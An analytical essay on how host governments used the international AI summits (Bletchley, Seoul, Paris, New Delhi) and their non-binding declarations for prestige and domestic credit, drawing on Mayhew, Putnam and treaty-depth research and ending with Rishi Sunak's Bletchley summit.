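# How governments use AI summits and their declarations for prestige and domestic politics

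## The AI summits, their declarations and what governments stood to gain

Heads of government, ministers and company executives have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park, where its codebreakers worked during the Second World War. South Korea, France and India held the next three, and Switzerland is due to host a fifth in Geneva in 2027. At each of the first four, governments endorsed a declaration that is not legally binding.

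No organisation owns the AI summits as a series. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) describes an "improvised sequence of summits" that relies heavily on the host country. The host chooses the name, the agenda and most of the guests, and leads the drafting of the declaration. This lets it decide, within limits, what will be announced on the last day.

### Four summits and their endorsers

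Rishi Sunak's government named its meeting the AI Safety Summit and limited it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models then available. Britain capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Seoul summit was partly online. Leaders met in a virtual session, The Korea Herald reported in *AI Seoul Summit adopts declaration on safe, innovative, inclusive AI*, and ministers met the next day. France then decided to "go big", as CSIS put it, with more than 1,000 participants.

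The summits took on more topics as their guest lists grew. Velasco writes in *The AI Summit Series* that Bletchley covered only safety, Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris had five workstreams, which included the future of work and "public interest AI". India arranged its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, one of which concerned trustworthy systems.

| Place and date | Host leader | Official name | Size | Main text | Endorsers |
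|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Rishi Sunak | AI Safety Summit | At most 100 people, from about 30 countries | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Yoon Suk Yeol, with Sunak as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit | 19 countries, by one press count; leaders met online | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU |
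| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Emmanuel Macron, with Narendra Modi as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 people, from more than 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the day; 61 countries in later reports |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | Narendra Modi | AI Impact Summit | Delegations from more than 100 countries | New Delhi declaration | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency |

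The numbers in the last column measure different things. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU under the words "the countries represented were" and does not mention signatures. Seoul produced two lists, one for leaders and one for ministers, and *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives both. CSIS's total of 11 for Seoul, against 29 for Bletchley, counts only the leaders' list. Comparing those two figures wrongly suggests that support collapsed, since the ministers' list is nearly as long as Bletchley's. China, however, was at Bletchley and is on neither Seoul list. Attendance at Seoul is also uncertain. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative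 AI* reported representatives of 19 countries, fewer than the 27 whose ministers put their names to the statement.

Published counts of signatories disagree most for the Paris summit. On 11 February 2025 the French presidency released an English text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which numbers 58 countries but lists Estonia twice, so the correct count is 57. It also lists fifteen organisations, among them UNESCO, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face, for a total of 73 entries. The French version of the same date, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), removes the second Estonia, adds Cambodia and keeps only two of the organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission. It therefore lists 58 different countries, and the copy published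 by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) agrees with it. Early press reports, such as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), also give 58.

The number 61 first appeared on 12 February, when AL24 News attributed it to the Élysée in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). The next day, *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (Climate Action, 2025) counted 61 countries plus the two blocs, or 63 signatories. The most likely explanation is that three more governments joined as the summit closed or just after. CSIS's wording, "61 countries and regional blocs", seems to include the blocs in the 61, whereas Climate Action counted them separately. In short, the official lists of 11 February have 58 countries, 61 is the best-supported later count, and the totals of 60 and 63 add the two blocs to those figures. Each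 of these counts includes the 27 EU member states.

The statement's wording was settled before the number of signatories was. The Council of the European Union (2025) sent the text to national delegations on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, as the statement "to be adopted" there.

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, more than India first announced. The list includes the United States and Britain, which were both missing from the Paris list.

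### What a non-binding declaration is, and what it costs

A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be legally binding. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires them to perform it in good faith, and a state that breaks it is legally answerable to the others. A non-binding declaration is a joint statement of governments' views and intentions that is not meant to create legal obligations. Parliaments do not have to ratify it, courts cannot enforce it, and a government that changes its mind can ignore it without breaking any law.

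At Bletchley, the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, while recognising that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Each government judges for itself what is appropriate. The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its endorsers "take note of" seven initiatives and guidance documents, a phrase that in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

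A few passages are definite enough for an outsider to check. The Bletchley governments said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did. The Seoul ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. That gives a task and a date, but the ministers stated only an ambition to have proposals to consider by then.

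So endorsing a declaration creates no legal obligations and usually costs a government nothing. The Paris text includes a new platform and incubator for public interest AI, but a footnote names nine founding members, and the other 49 countries that endorsed the text could welcome the project without paying for it.

Endorsing a declaration still exposes a government to political pressure, which is harder to measure. Opponents and journalists can quote the declaration back at the government, and diplomats can cite it as agreed language in the next negotiation. Hosts can also ask for a progress report. In the programme for Seoul, published as the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the organisers said that "a limited number of participants" would have to say how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. This pressure was mild and applied only to the participants the organisers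 picked.

Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi text, which suggests that none of them found anything in it burdensome. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris text, which suggests that they saw some drawback to signing, though they may have refused because refusing itself benefited them.

### Credit, prestige and the people watching

If governments give up so little by endorsing a declaration, even a small gain can make it worthwhile. The standard terms for that gain come from the American political scientist David Mayhew. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), he assumed that members of Congress want above all to be re-elected, and from this he derived three activities that they would spend their time on.

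**Advertising** means spreading one's name and a favourable image while saying little or nothing about any issue. On the eve of the Paris summit, Macron posted a compilation of AI-generated fake videos of himself, joked about them, and added that AI could do big things for health care and energy. The post publicised the summit and presented him as good-humoured, but had little substance on AI.

**Credit-claiming** is acting so that an audience believes a politician personally caused something it likes, whether or not that is true. For example, CSIS reports that France announced it had secured commitments to invest more than €109 billion. The word "secured" gives the host credit for the commitments, although companies invest for many reasons.

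**Position-taking** means publicly stating a judgement that an audience wants to hear. US Vice-President JD Vance did this in Paris when he warned that hasty legislation could kill AI and urged Europe to view the technology with optimism.

These activities succeed under different conditions. Vance's speech could please its audience even if no European law ever changed. To claim credit, a politician needs a visible result that he or she could plausibly have brought about. Mayhew thought this was a serious obstacle for a legislator, who is one of 535 and cannot easily claim responsibility for a major law. He argued that members therefore prefer to claim credit for small local benefits that nobody else is claiming. A summit host doesn't have this problem, because a summit has only one or two hosts. An ordinary endorser, as one of 58 or 90, is in a situation much closer to the legislator's and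 can do little with its signature except take a position.

Mayhew's scheme has to be adapted somewhat to fit governments. It describes individual politicians facing an election, whereas Macron, in his second consecutive term, could not stand at the next one. He and other leaders also want things that voters do not give, including **prestige**, which here means standing in the eyes of other states. Unlike credit, which any audience can give a politician, prestige belongs to a country and only other governments can give it. They do so by sending a president where they might have sent a junior minister, or by treating the country as one whose views on AI they have to hear. Prestige is also relative, so a state that gains it does so partly at the expense of others. CSIS judged that Macron used the summit to portray France as "the AI leader in Europe". That is an outside interpretation, but his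 speech gives it some support, since he dwelt on how well France's nuclear power plants suited it to meet AI's demand for energy.

Prestige and domestic political benefit are connected, since a leader can point to the foreign guests at a summit as proof of the country's standing, though voters may not be impressed.

A government at a summit may be addressing any of six audiences, often in the same speech:

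- Voters, who may reward a leader for looking competent or for jobs. Signatories address them as well as hosts. In *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources told the public at home that the country had agreed to the text.
- The leader's own party, whose members decide whether the leader stays and who want evidence of success between elections.
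- Investors, who choose where to build data centres and fund companies. In his speech of 10 February 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron greeted entrepreneurs and investors in the same breath as heads of state.
- AI companies, whose executives a host wants in the room and whose goodwill it may need afterwards. At Seoul, senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the ministers' session.
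- Other governments, the only source of prestige in the sense used here.
- Posterity. The British hosts, in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), called their meeting "the first of its kind" and its declaration "a landmark agreement" on the day it ended, before anyone could know what it would lead to.

These audiences may care about different things. An investor wants to hear about electricity and planning permission, while a foreign ministry may care mostly about who sat next to whom.

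### Two claims about the search for credit

Unsurprisingly, governments seek credit from summits. There are two main competing views on how this affected the AI summits.

The **dilution claim** is that hosts' pursuit of credit weakened summit outcomes. The argument is that a host that wants many signatories has a reason to cut any passage that might put one off, and these tend to be the passages that would oblige governments to do something. A host may also move the agenda towards subjects that yield better announcements, such as investment. Complaints about thin results were common by 2025. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, given the lack of tangible results. The dilution claim goes further than these complaints by attributing the thin results to hosts' pursuit of credit.

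The **political-will claim** is that leaders spent time, money and authority on the summits only because they could expect credit for it. Heads of government have little free time, and on this view they would not have given any of it to AI safety without a reward. Velasco and colleagues support part of this argument. They hold that the involvement of heads of state helped push governments and companies to act, and they name voluntary safety commitments by AI companies and new national safety institutes among the early results. They drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, so they were well informed about the events and perhaps inclined to view them favourably. The political-will claim also depends on why the heads of state came, which is a separate question.

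Both claims depend on what the same governments would have done if meeting had brought them no credit, which nobody can observe. Both also depend on motives, for which the evidence is uneven. Governments' public statements are themselves part of the effort to win credit. Insiders may speak more frankly to reporters, but for reasons of their own. Otherwise, observers have to infer motives from conduct, such as which demands a host dropped and when. Both claims could also be true of the same summit, since a leader's wish for applause could have led to the meeting and also weakened its declaration.

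## How a host government earns credit from a summit

AI policy rarely gives a politician anything visible to claim credit for. Legislation takes years, companies build the systems, and voters don't notice an accident that a regulator prevented. A summit has a fixed date and a known organiser, and it ends with a text, so hosting one is an unusually good way to claim credit on AI policy. However, the host can lose that credit to someone else at every stage.

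### From choosing a subject to handing over

A host government starts by claiming a subject that no rival already leads on. The OECD, the G7 and the United Nations all had broader work on AI under way, but Velasco and colleagues argue that no other forum concentrated on the most capable systems, and they count this niche among the reasons the early summits succeeded. A host also needs other governments to accept its standing to lead on the subject, and it cannot force them to. Velasco and colleagues note that the early hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety and that later ones might have less. A larger organisation may also take over the subject, in which case all its members share the credit for what follows.

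Britain's success in associating itself with frontier AI safety also gave each later host a reason to choose a different theme, even if nobody objected to that one. Another summit on frontier safety alone would have reminded people of Bletchley Park.

The host has the most freedom over the summit's name, venue and guest list. By choosing Bletchley Park, Britain reminded its guests of its part in the early history of computing. The host cannot control who attends, since a president may decline or send a minister. Attendance affects bargaining as well as appearances. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) explains that governments prefer to bargain with a head of government because such a person can usually deliver more at home. However, reporters may find an eminent guest's speech more interesting than the host's.

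A summit's guest list is disputable evidence of its host's intentions. Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), wrote that civil society groups had great difficulty getting into the Paris summit and that governments met behind closed doors on its second day. (DFRLab is a digital research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.) He compared hosting an AI summit to hosting the Olympic Games, which countries compete to do out of pride even though they generally don't recover the cost. He concluded that nobody intends these summits to have real impact. His evidence shows who had access to the discussions, but it doesn't establish that conclusion, because a host that wanted a serious negotiation might also have kept the talks private.

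A host government can earn credit by saving announcements for the summit. Ministries and companies have news all year, and if they release it over the same two days, a dozen unrelated items look like results of the summit. The host gets credit even if every pledge would have gone ahead anyway. It can order its own ministries to wait but can only ask companies to. The plan fails if the news leaks, if something bigger happens that week or if a journalist recognises an old announcement. A company can also say that an investment was its own decision, which is usually true.

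The host then needs a declaration, so that it can say the leaders agreed on something and that it got them to agree. Their speeches show only that they attended. The host leads the drafting and can settle the wording early, as France did, but it cannot make anyone sign. One prominent refusal can push the agreement out of the news coverage. Komaitis remarked that the tension between the United States and other governments became apparent in Paris only when news broke that Washington would not sign. The credit may then go to the government that refused. Putnam observes in a footnote that leaders sometimes "benefit domestically by loudly rejecting a proffered international deal".

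A head of government can present a summit's result at home more easily than almost anyone else. Putnam argues that appearing on the world stage normally gives heads of government an advantage over the domestic opposition, partly because of the media attention. An opposition leader cannot convene a summit of governments. The host also chooses which number to put in the first line of the press release and who stands next to whom in the photograph. But it cannot control how much voters care, and others can claim the same result. The Seoul and Paris summits each had a co-chair who could tell his own public that he had led the summit.

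Finally, a host earns credit when another country holds the next summit. This is evidence that other governments thought the event worth repeating, a claim the first host cannot credibly make itself. The Bletchley governments' plan to meet again led to another summit but did not determine what it would cover. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected summits every six to twelve months that would coordinate government testing of frontier models. He was right about the timing, as the intervals up to New Delhi were about six, nine and twelve months, but by then the agenda had spread far beyond testing.

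A new host may also get credit for what the previous host arranged. At the Seoul summit, governments obtained promises from companies to present their risk management plans at the Paris summit, which gave France something to show as host. For the sake of continuity, Velasco and colleagues propose that the previous, current and next hosts plan together as a "troika", and that governments choose each host two years ahead. This would also let a former host keep some of the credit, which would give it a reason to keep working on the subject.

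### Bargaining abroad and at home

At each of these steps the host has to satisfy both foreigners and its own public. Putnam called this a **two-level game**. A leader sits at an international table with foreign counterparts and at a domestic table with party figures, ministries, interest groups and political advisers. A move that makes sense at one table may be damaging at the other. For example, raising energy prices might please foreign partners but lose the leader an election.

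Putnam divides the process into bargaining between governments (Level I) and the decision at home on whether to accept the outcome (Level II). He uses "ratification" for any process at home that an agreement must survive, with or without a formal vote. A country's **win-set** is the set of all agreements that would survive ratification. Governments can agree only on something in all their win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a larger win-set also weakens a country's negotiator, because other governments can push a leader further if they know that almost anything would be accepted at home. A leader who can truthfully say "my parliament would never pass it" is harder to push.

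No parliament has to approve a summit declaration, but a leader's party, coalition partners, national industry and press may still object, which amounts to an informal sort of ratification. A vague text is acceptable to nearly all of them in nearly every country. By Putnam's reasoning, the host is in a weak position. Its guests know that it has promised a declaration by the last afternoon and would rather have a thin one than none, so each of them risks little by asking for cuts to the text. Putnam was writing mostly about deals with large material stakes, so this extension of his reasoning is plausible but not something he showed.

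Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit, which did change policy. The West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. The American president Jimmy Carter agreed to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980, and Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. The governments carried out virtually all of these commitments. Putnam argues that in each country a minority inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and that the foreign pressure helped that minority win. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed". Putnam thinks the governments would very probably not have made these changes on the same scale or at the same time without the summit, though he admits that this is hard to establish.

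The Bonn summit shows that a leader can pursue political advantage and still achieve substantive results. Putnam lists three kinds of motive for a chief negotiator: improving the leader's standing at home, shifting the domestic balance towards policies the leader already prefers, and serving the leader's idea of the national interest. Schmidt had at least the first two, since his allies wanted a stimulus before the 1980 election. An AI summit could work the same way if a minister who wanted a testing institute used the approaching date to get a reluctant treasury to fund it.

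By 1988, however, Putnam thought that Western summits had come to emphasise publicity over substance. Heads of government gain what he calls "transaction benefits" from the attention an international meeting brings. He suspected that they had designed recent summits to gain these benefits without seeking substantive agreements, which are hard to reach. His suspicion is close to the dilution claim, though he published it thirty-five years before the Bletchley summit. He adds that a substantive agreement may increase the benefits, so publicity and substance don't always conflict.

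### Why more signatures can mean a weaker text

The argument that hosts weaken declarations to gain more endorsements depends on a trade-off between breadth, the number of governments that endorse a text, and depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A text can therefore sound ambitious but be shallow if every government that endorses it was already doing what it describes.

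A host government can report that states kept every commitment from the last summit, but they may have done so because they chose commitments that were easy to keep. "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) raises this doubt about the finding that states mostly keep their treaties even though nobody punishes them for cheating. It compares the finding to that of a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals and then counts no more wrong notes at concerts than before. The orchestras may simply have switched to easier pieces.

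Downs and colleagues support the point with a model of two countries that each start with a 100 percent tariff. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation. A 5 percent cut requires the threat of two periods of retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the logic may apply to AI summits, where nobody threatens any punishment. If it does, the declarations would have been shallow whatever the hosts wanted.

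In 1980, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal offered another reason for weak agreements. His **law of the least ambitious program** holds that when states can act only if all the significant parties agree, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*). The law assumes that a decision needs everyone's consent, that states act rationally on their expectations, and that each cares only about its own gains. Underdal allowed that arguments, pressure or side-payments (compensation in some other form) can move a reluctant state. In the 1980s, other European governments isolated Britain on pollution from large power stations by compensating its allies, and Britain gave way.

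Underdal later narrowed the law to parties that the others cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force although the United States had repudiated it, so even a superpower may lack a veto. This qualification is especially important for AI summits because no rule sets how many governments must endorse a declaration. Any host could publish a demanding text that only twelve governments endorsed. A reluctant government therefore has a veto only to the extent that the host wants its endorsement, and a host that wants every guest to endorse the declaration gives each of them a veto.

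The pursuit of credit could do damage here that the ordinary difficulty of agreement would not. Supporting the dilution claim requires evidence that the host gave up something it could have kept, either by cutting a passage to win a signature it did not need or by inviting reluctant governments to make the list of signatories longer. A weak declaration is not enough, because Underdal's law and the absence of punishment are both reasons to expect one anyway.

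Hovi and Sprinz add that if a measure stays in force until everyone agrees to end it, the most enthusiastic party can protect it, just as the least enthusiastic could have blocked its adoption. They give the example of French support for European farm subsidies. Commitments made at AI summits have no such protection, because every host starts a new text and can drop an earlier commitment by leaving it out.

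### A model of the host's choice

A small model makes the two competing claims easier to compare. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not fitted to data from any summit. Let s be the depth of the declaration, from 0 for a text that changes nothing to 10 for the most demanding text on the table. Suppose that each extra unit of depth drives away ten governments, so that the number of endorsers is

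N = 10(10 − s)

An empty text has 100 endorsers and the most demanding one has none. The host picks the depth that gives it the most credit, where credit is

C = N^a · s^(1−a)

The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the host's credit comes from breadth. It is close to 1 if the host's audience counts the countries that signed, and close to 0 if the audience reads the text. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, the host earns no credit for a declaration that has many signatures but no content, or for a strict one that nobody endorses.

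The depth that maximises C also maximises its logarithm, which is easier to work with. Substituting for N gives

ln C = a ln 10 + a ln(10 − s) + (1 − a) ln s

At the maximum, the gain from a little more depth equals the loss from the endorsers it drives away:

(1 − a)/s = a/(10 − s)

Multiplying out gives (1 − a)(10 − s) = as, so s = 10(1 − a) and the number of endorsers is 100a. With a = 0.3 the host chooses a depth of 7 and gets 30 endorsers, and with a = 0.9 it chooses a depth of 1 and gets 90. These totals happen to resemble Bletchley's and New Delhi's, but they aren't evidence of how deep either text is. The model leaves out invitations, and Britain's list was short partly because Britain invited few countries.

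A leader will convene a summit only if the credit outweighs the money, time and diplomatic favours it takes. The model has so far left this decision out by assuming that there will be a summit. To include it, take the host with a = 0.9 and suppose that the money, time and favours are together equivalent to 40 units of credit. The table shows what happens if other governments or critics can insist on a minimum depth.

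| Depth the host must accept | Endorsers | Host's credit | Does it convene at a cost of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (its own choice) | 90 | 57.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 60 | 45.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 50 | 39.7 | No |
| 7 | 30 | 25.9 | No |

If critics insist on a depth of 7, they get no summit and no declaration. This host wants signatures, which makes its text shallow but is also why it convenes at all. Left to itself, it chooses a depth of 1, but it would still convene at any depth up to almost 5. So even if a summit depends on the host's wish for credit, it doesn't follow that the weakest text was needed to get one. That depends on how close the host was to not convening.

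In the model, the strength of a leader's desire for credit determines whether there is a summit, while the depth of the text depends on what the audience rewards. If a leader came to value every kind of credit twice as much, the leader would be willing to pay twice the cost for a summit, but the best depth for the text would not change.

The model's least secure assumption is that deeper commitments always drive governments away. Downs and colleagues suggested that this might be why regimes with many members tend to cooperate only shallowly, but they wrote "We do not know" about whether states must choose between depth and broad membership. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the idea on more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer states ratified treaties with more specific obligations,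 which is consistent with the model. But provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference, and provisions for assistance and for settling disputes increased ratification. On this evidence, a host could add progress reports or help for poorer countries without losing many signatories, while numerical targets would be riskier. The data cover only binding treaties that negotiators had managed to conclude, which limits how far the result applies to summit declarations.

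Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, used a formal bargaining model to show that, for many problems, there is a trade-off between breadth of membership and depth of commitment only if all members must adopt the same level of policy. Summit hosts can avoid this trade-off by keeping the main declaration broad and attaching smaller projects for willing participants, such as the public interest AI platform in Paris, which had nine founding members. Anyone who measures depth from the main declaration alone will miss these projects.

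A shallow text can be the better choice. In the climate model of *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, loose agreements among many countries were better for welfare than tight ones among a few, although they did not last as long. A critic of a diluted declaration therefore has to explain why a deeper text with fewer endorsers would have achieved more.

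### What each claim predicts

If the claims are worth arguing about, they should lead to different expectations about things that outsiders can observe.

| Comparison | If the dilution claim is right | If the political-will claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Between hosts | Hosts that advertise the number of signatures accept weaker texts from similar guests. They cut demanding passages when a government they want on the list objects | Leaders who expect more personal credit give more time, money and authority. Where a leader expects little, officials meet without heads of government or nobody offers to host |
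| Over time | Each host tries to beat the last total, so lists lengthen and texts weaken | Repeating an old summit earns less credit, so leaders lose interest unless a host finds a new subject or a new kind of announcement |
| After a leader leaves office | Commitments that the leader chose for the announcement lapse, because little in them bound anyone | The successor gets little credit for a predecessor's project, and so renames it, shrinks it or neglects it |

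Other explanations could produce several of the same patterns. A longer guest list brings in governments that disagree more, so Underdal's law would predict a weaker text even if no host cared about credit. A change of government in a powerful country could also weaken the text. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states face the trade-off in their initial agreement but not in later ones. If that held for the AI summits, texts among the same countries should have grown deeper with practice, and a decline would need explaining. The comparison is loose because each AI host changed the agenda and the guests, so each summit partly resembled an initial agreement.

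Evidence from after a leader leaves is particularly hard to interpret, because both claims predict that the work will decline. Britain and South Korea offer cases to examine, since each has changed leaders since hosting. If an institute kept its budget under a rival party, that would count against a strong version of the political-will claim, that the work needs a leader who benefits from it. A weaker version, that someone had to benefit at the beginning, could still be true.

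Evidence from inside the negotiations would better distinguish between the claims. An early draft containing a firm commitment would directly support the dilution claim if the host removed the commitment to gain one more signature and no government it needed had objected. The political-will claim could be tested by comparing the summits with meetings on the same subjects that brought no leader publicity, such as working sessions of the national AI safety institutes. If officials at those meetings obtained comparable money and commitments, leaders' hopes of credit were not necessary. If they obtained them only after a head of government took an interest, the claim would be stronger, but it would still need evidence that the leader's motive was credit.

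## Rishi Sunak and the Bletchley Park summit

The idea of a British AI summit was five years old when Rishi Sunak took it up. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, recounts that a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in April 2018, to be held in London by the end of 2019. The committee wanted a discussion of the ethical use of AI and thought many hopes and fears about the technology were "out of kilter with reality". Theresa May, Boris Johnson and Liz Truss all left office without holding such a summit. This slightly supports the claim about political will, since any of them could have used the proposal. But the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made AI much more prominent by the time Sunak acted, which might have tempted any prime minister to hold a summit.

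### From a private meeting to a public announcement

In May 2023 Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), drawing on two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a statement comparing the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit in November, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release. The statement became public only about a week after the meeting, so either the executives had signed it in advance or someone misremembered. If the account is broadly right, Sunak raised the risks in private, which suggests that his interest in them went beyond publicity.

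The government announced the summit on 7 June, while Sunak was in Washington to see President Biden. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, also reported that Palantir, an American software company, had chosen Britain for its European AI headquarters, that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices, and that there would be more scholarships for study in Britain and the United States. It included approving quotes about the summit from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The government also said in the release that leaving the European Union allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely" on AI. The release gave no venue and no date beyond "this autumn".

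Five days later Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said innovators should choose Britain because of its leadership, meaning his own government's. He wanted Britain to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". He also announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models.

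According to TIME, officials in Downing Street were still trying to work out what that phrase meant. The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers a company obtains by training a model and guards as its most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials then found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and they privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake. Sunak had therefore claimed credit for an agreement before anyone had settled its terms. But the claim had some substance, because British officials did later test several models before their release.

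### Four suggested motives

By the autumn Sunak was deeply unpopular, and he had to hold an election by January 2025. Commentators offered several reasons why an AI summit would appeal to a prime minister in that position, some much better supported than others.

The best-documented motive for the summit is the wish to restore Britain's standing after Brexit. The government brought up Brexit unprompted in its first press release. In *Rishi Sunak's three goals for AI summit*, an analysis for The Times, Smyth (2023) described "geopolitical respectability" as the central aim of Sunak's foreign policy over the previous year. A summit without diplomatic quarrels would let him claim that Britain was again helping to address the world's biggest problems.

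The idea that Sunak wanted a legacy is mostly an inference. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, suggested that Sunak might have seen AI as his best chance of one, with perhaps less than a year left in office. Gill thought this could explain why Britain rushed to hold an international summit before it had settled its own rules. At London Tech Week, Sunak hoped that researchers visiting the British Library in 200 years would find that his government had shown courage and vision, and at Bletchley he spoke of leaving "an extraordinary legacy of hope and opportunity". But politicians often talk like this, and it doesn't establish why he called the summit. Gill added that Sunak should be taken at his word that the subject mattered, particularly as the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

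Sunak's familiarity with AI is documented, but it is unclear how far it influenced him. He reminded the London audience that he had doubled the number of AI scholarships as chancellor, and Smyth described him as immersed in the details of large language models. Such familiarity gives a leader less to learn before hosting a summit on the subject and makes a claim to have brought the summit about easier to believe.

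Under the heading of "raw politics", the reporter Smyth wrote that Downing Street hoped talk of AI would contrast the "tech-savvy" Sunak, aged 43, with the 61-year-old Labour leader, Keir Starmer, and help Sunak look like the candidate of the future. Smyth found it hard to imagine anyone choosing a party for its protection against a "robot apocalypse". Sunak didn't make the comparison with Starmer himself, and his speeches in London in June and October and at Bletchley in November do not mention Starmer or the Labour Party.

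Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave an official explanation for the summit's focus on frontier risks. He said that Sunak picked existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). This is a sensible reason for a diplomat to give, but a host looking for credit would also have wanted a subject that no other forum had claimed.

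### The speech of 26 October

On 26 October, six days before the summit, Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. He stood in front of the Conservative slogan "Long-term decisions for a brighter future". He had told his party's conference that he would break with short-term politics, and he now presented AI as an example of doing so. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said it would have been easy to talk only about the technology's benefits, but he was going to be honest about the risks. He contrasted the right thing with the easy thing four times, and near the end he echoed the slogan, saying "you can trust me to make the right long-term decisions".

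Sunak listed risks ranging from fraud and cyberattacks to chemical weapons and, in the most extreme case, the loss of human control over AI, which he told people not to lose sleep over. His claims about his government's response were national and competitive. He said Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country, would have "the world's first AI Safety Institute" and was doing "far more than other countries to keep you safe".

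In Mayhew's terms, the speech combined position-taking with credit-claiming. Listeners could see that Sunak had taken the danger seriously, even though they could not check whether he had made them any safer from something that might never happen. He could also claim credit for the new institute, because his government could fund it and set it up without anyone else's agreement.

Conservative MPs could pass on the message. Luke Evans told readers of his website that he had been invited to hear the speech, and repeated its line that "the future of AI is safe AI" (Evans, 2023). But the press picked up a less flattering message. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor and former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought Sunak had struggled to balance reassurance with warnings of extinction. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2023), he cited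 a newspaper headline saying that Sunak had told people not to be alarmist about AI while admitting that it could be as dangerous as nuclear war.

Smyth thought the focus on AI was unlikely to reassure Conservatives, who already worried that Sunak's other long-term decisions had no common theme. Those decisions that autumn included cancelling part of a high-speed railway, banning smoking and replacing the A-level school examinations.

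### Bletchley Park and the invitation to China

The government named Bletchley Park as the venue on 24 August. Ministers drew on the site's wartime story of British scientists using new technology to defend the free world. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened the summit by recalling how the country's best scientific minds had gathered there during the war. Sunak began his closing statement with Alan Turing and the Enigma cipher, and ended it by hoping that the summit would prove "worthy of its place in the story of Bletchley Park".

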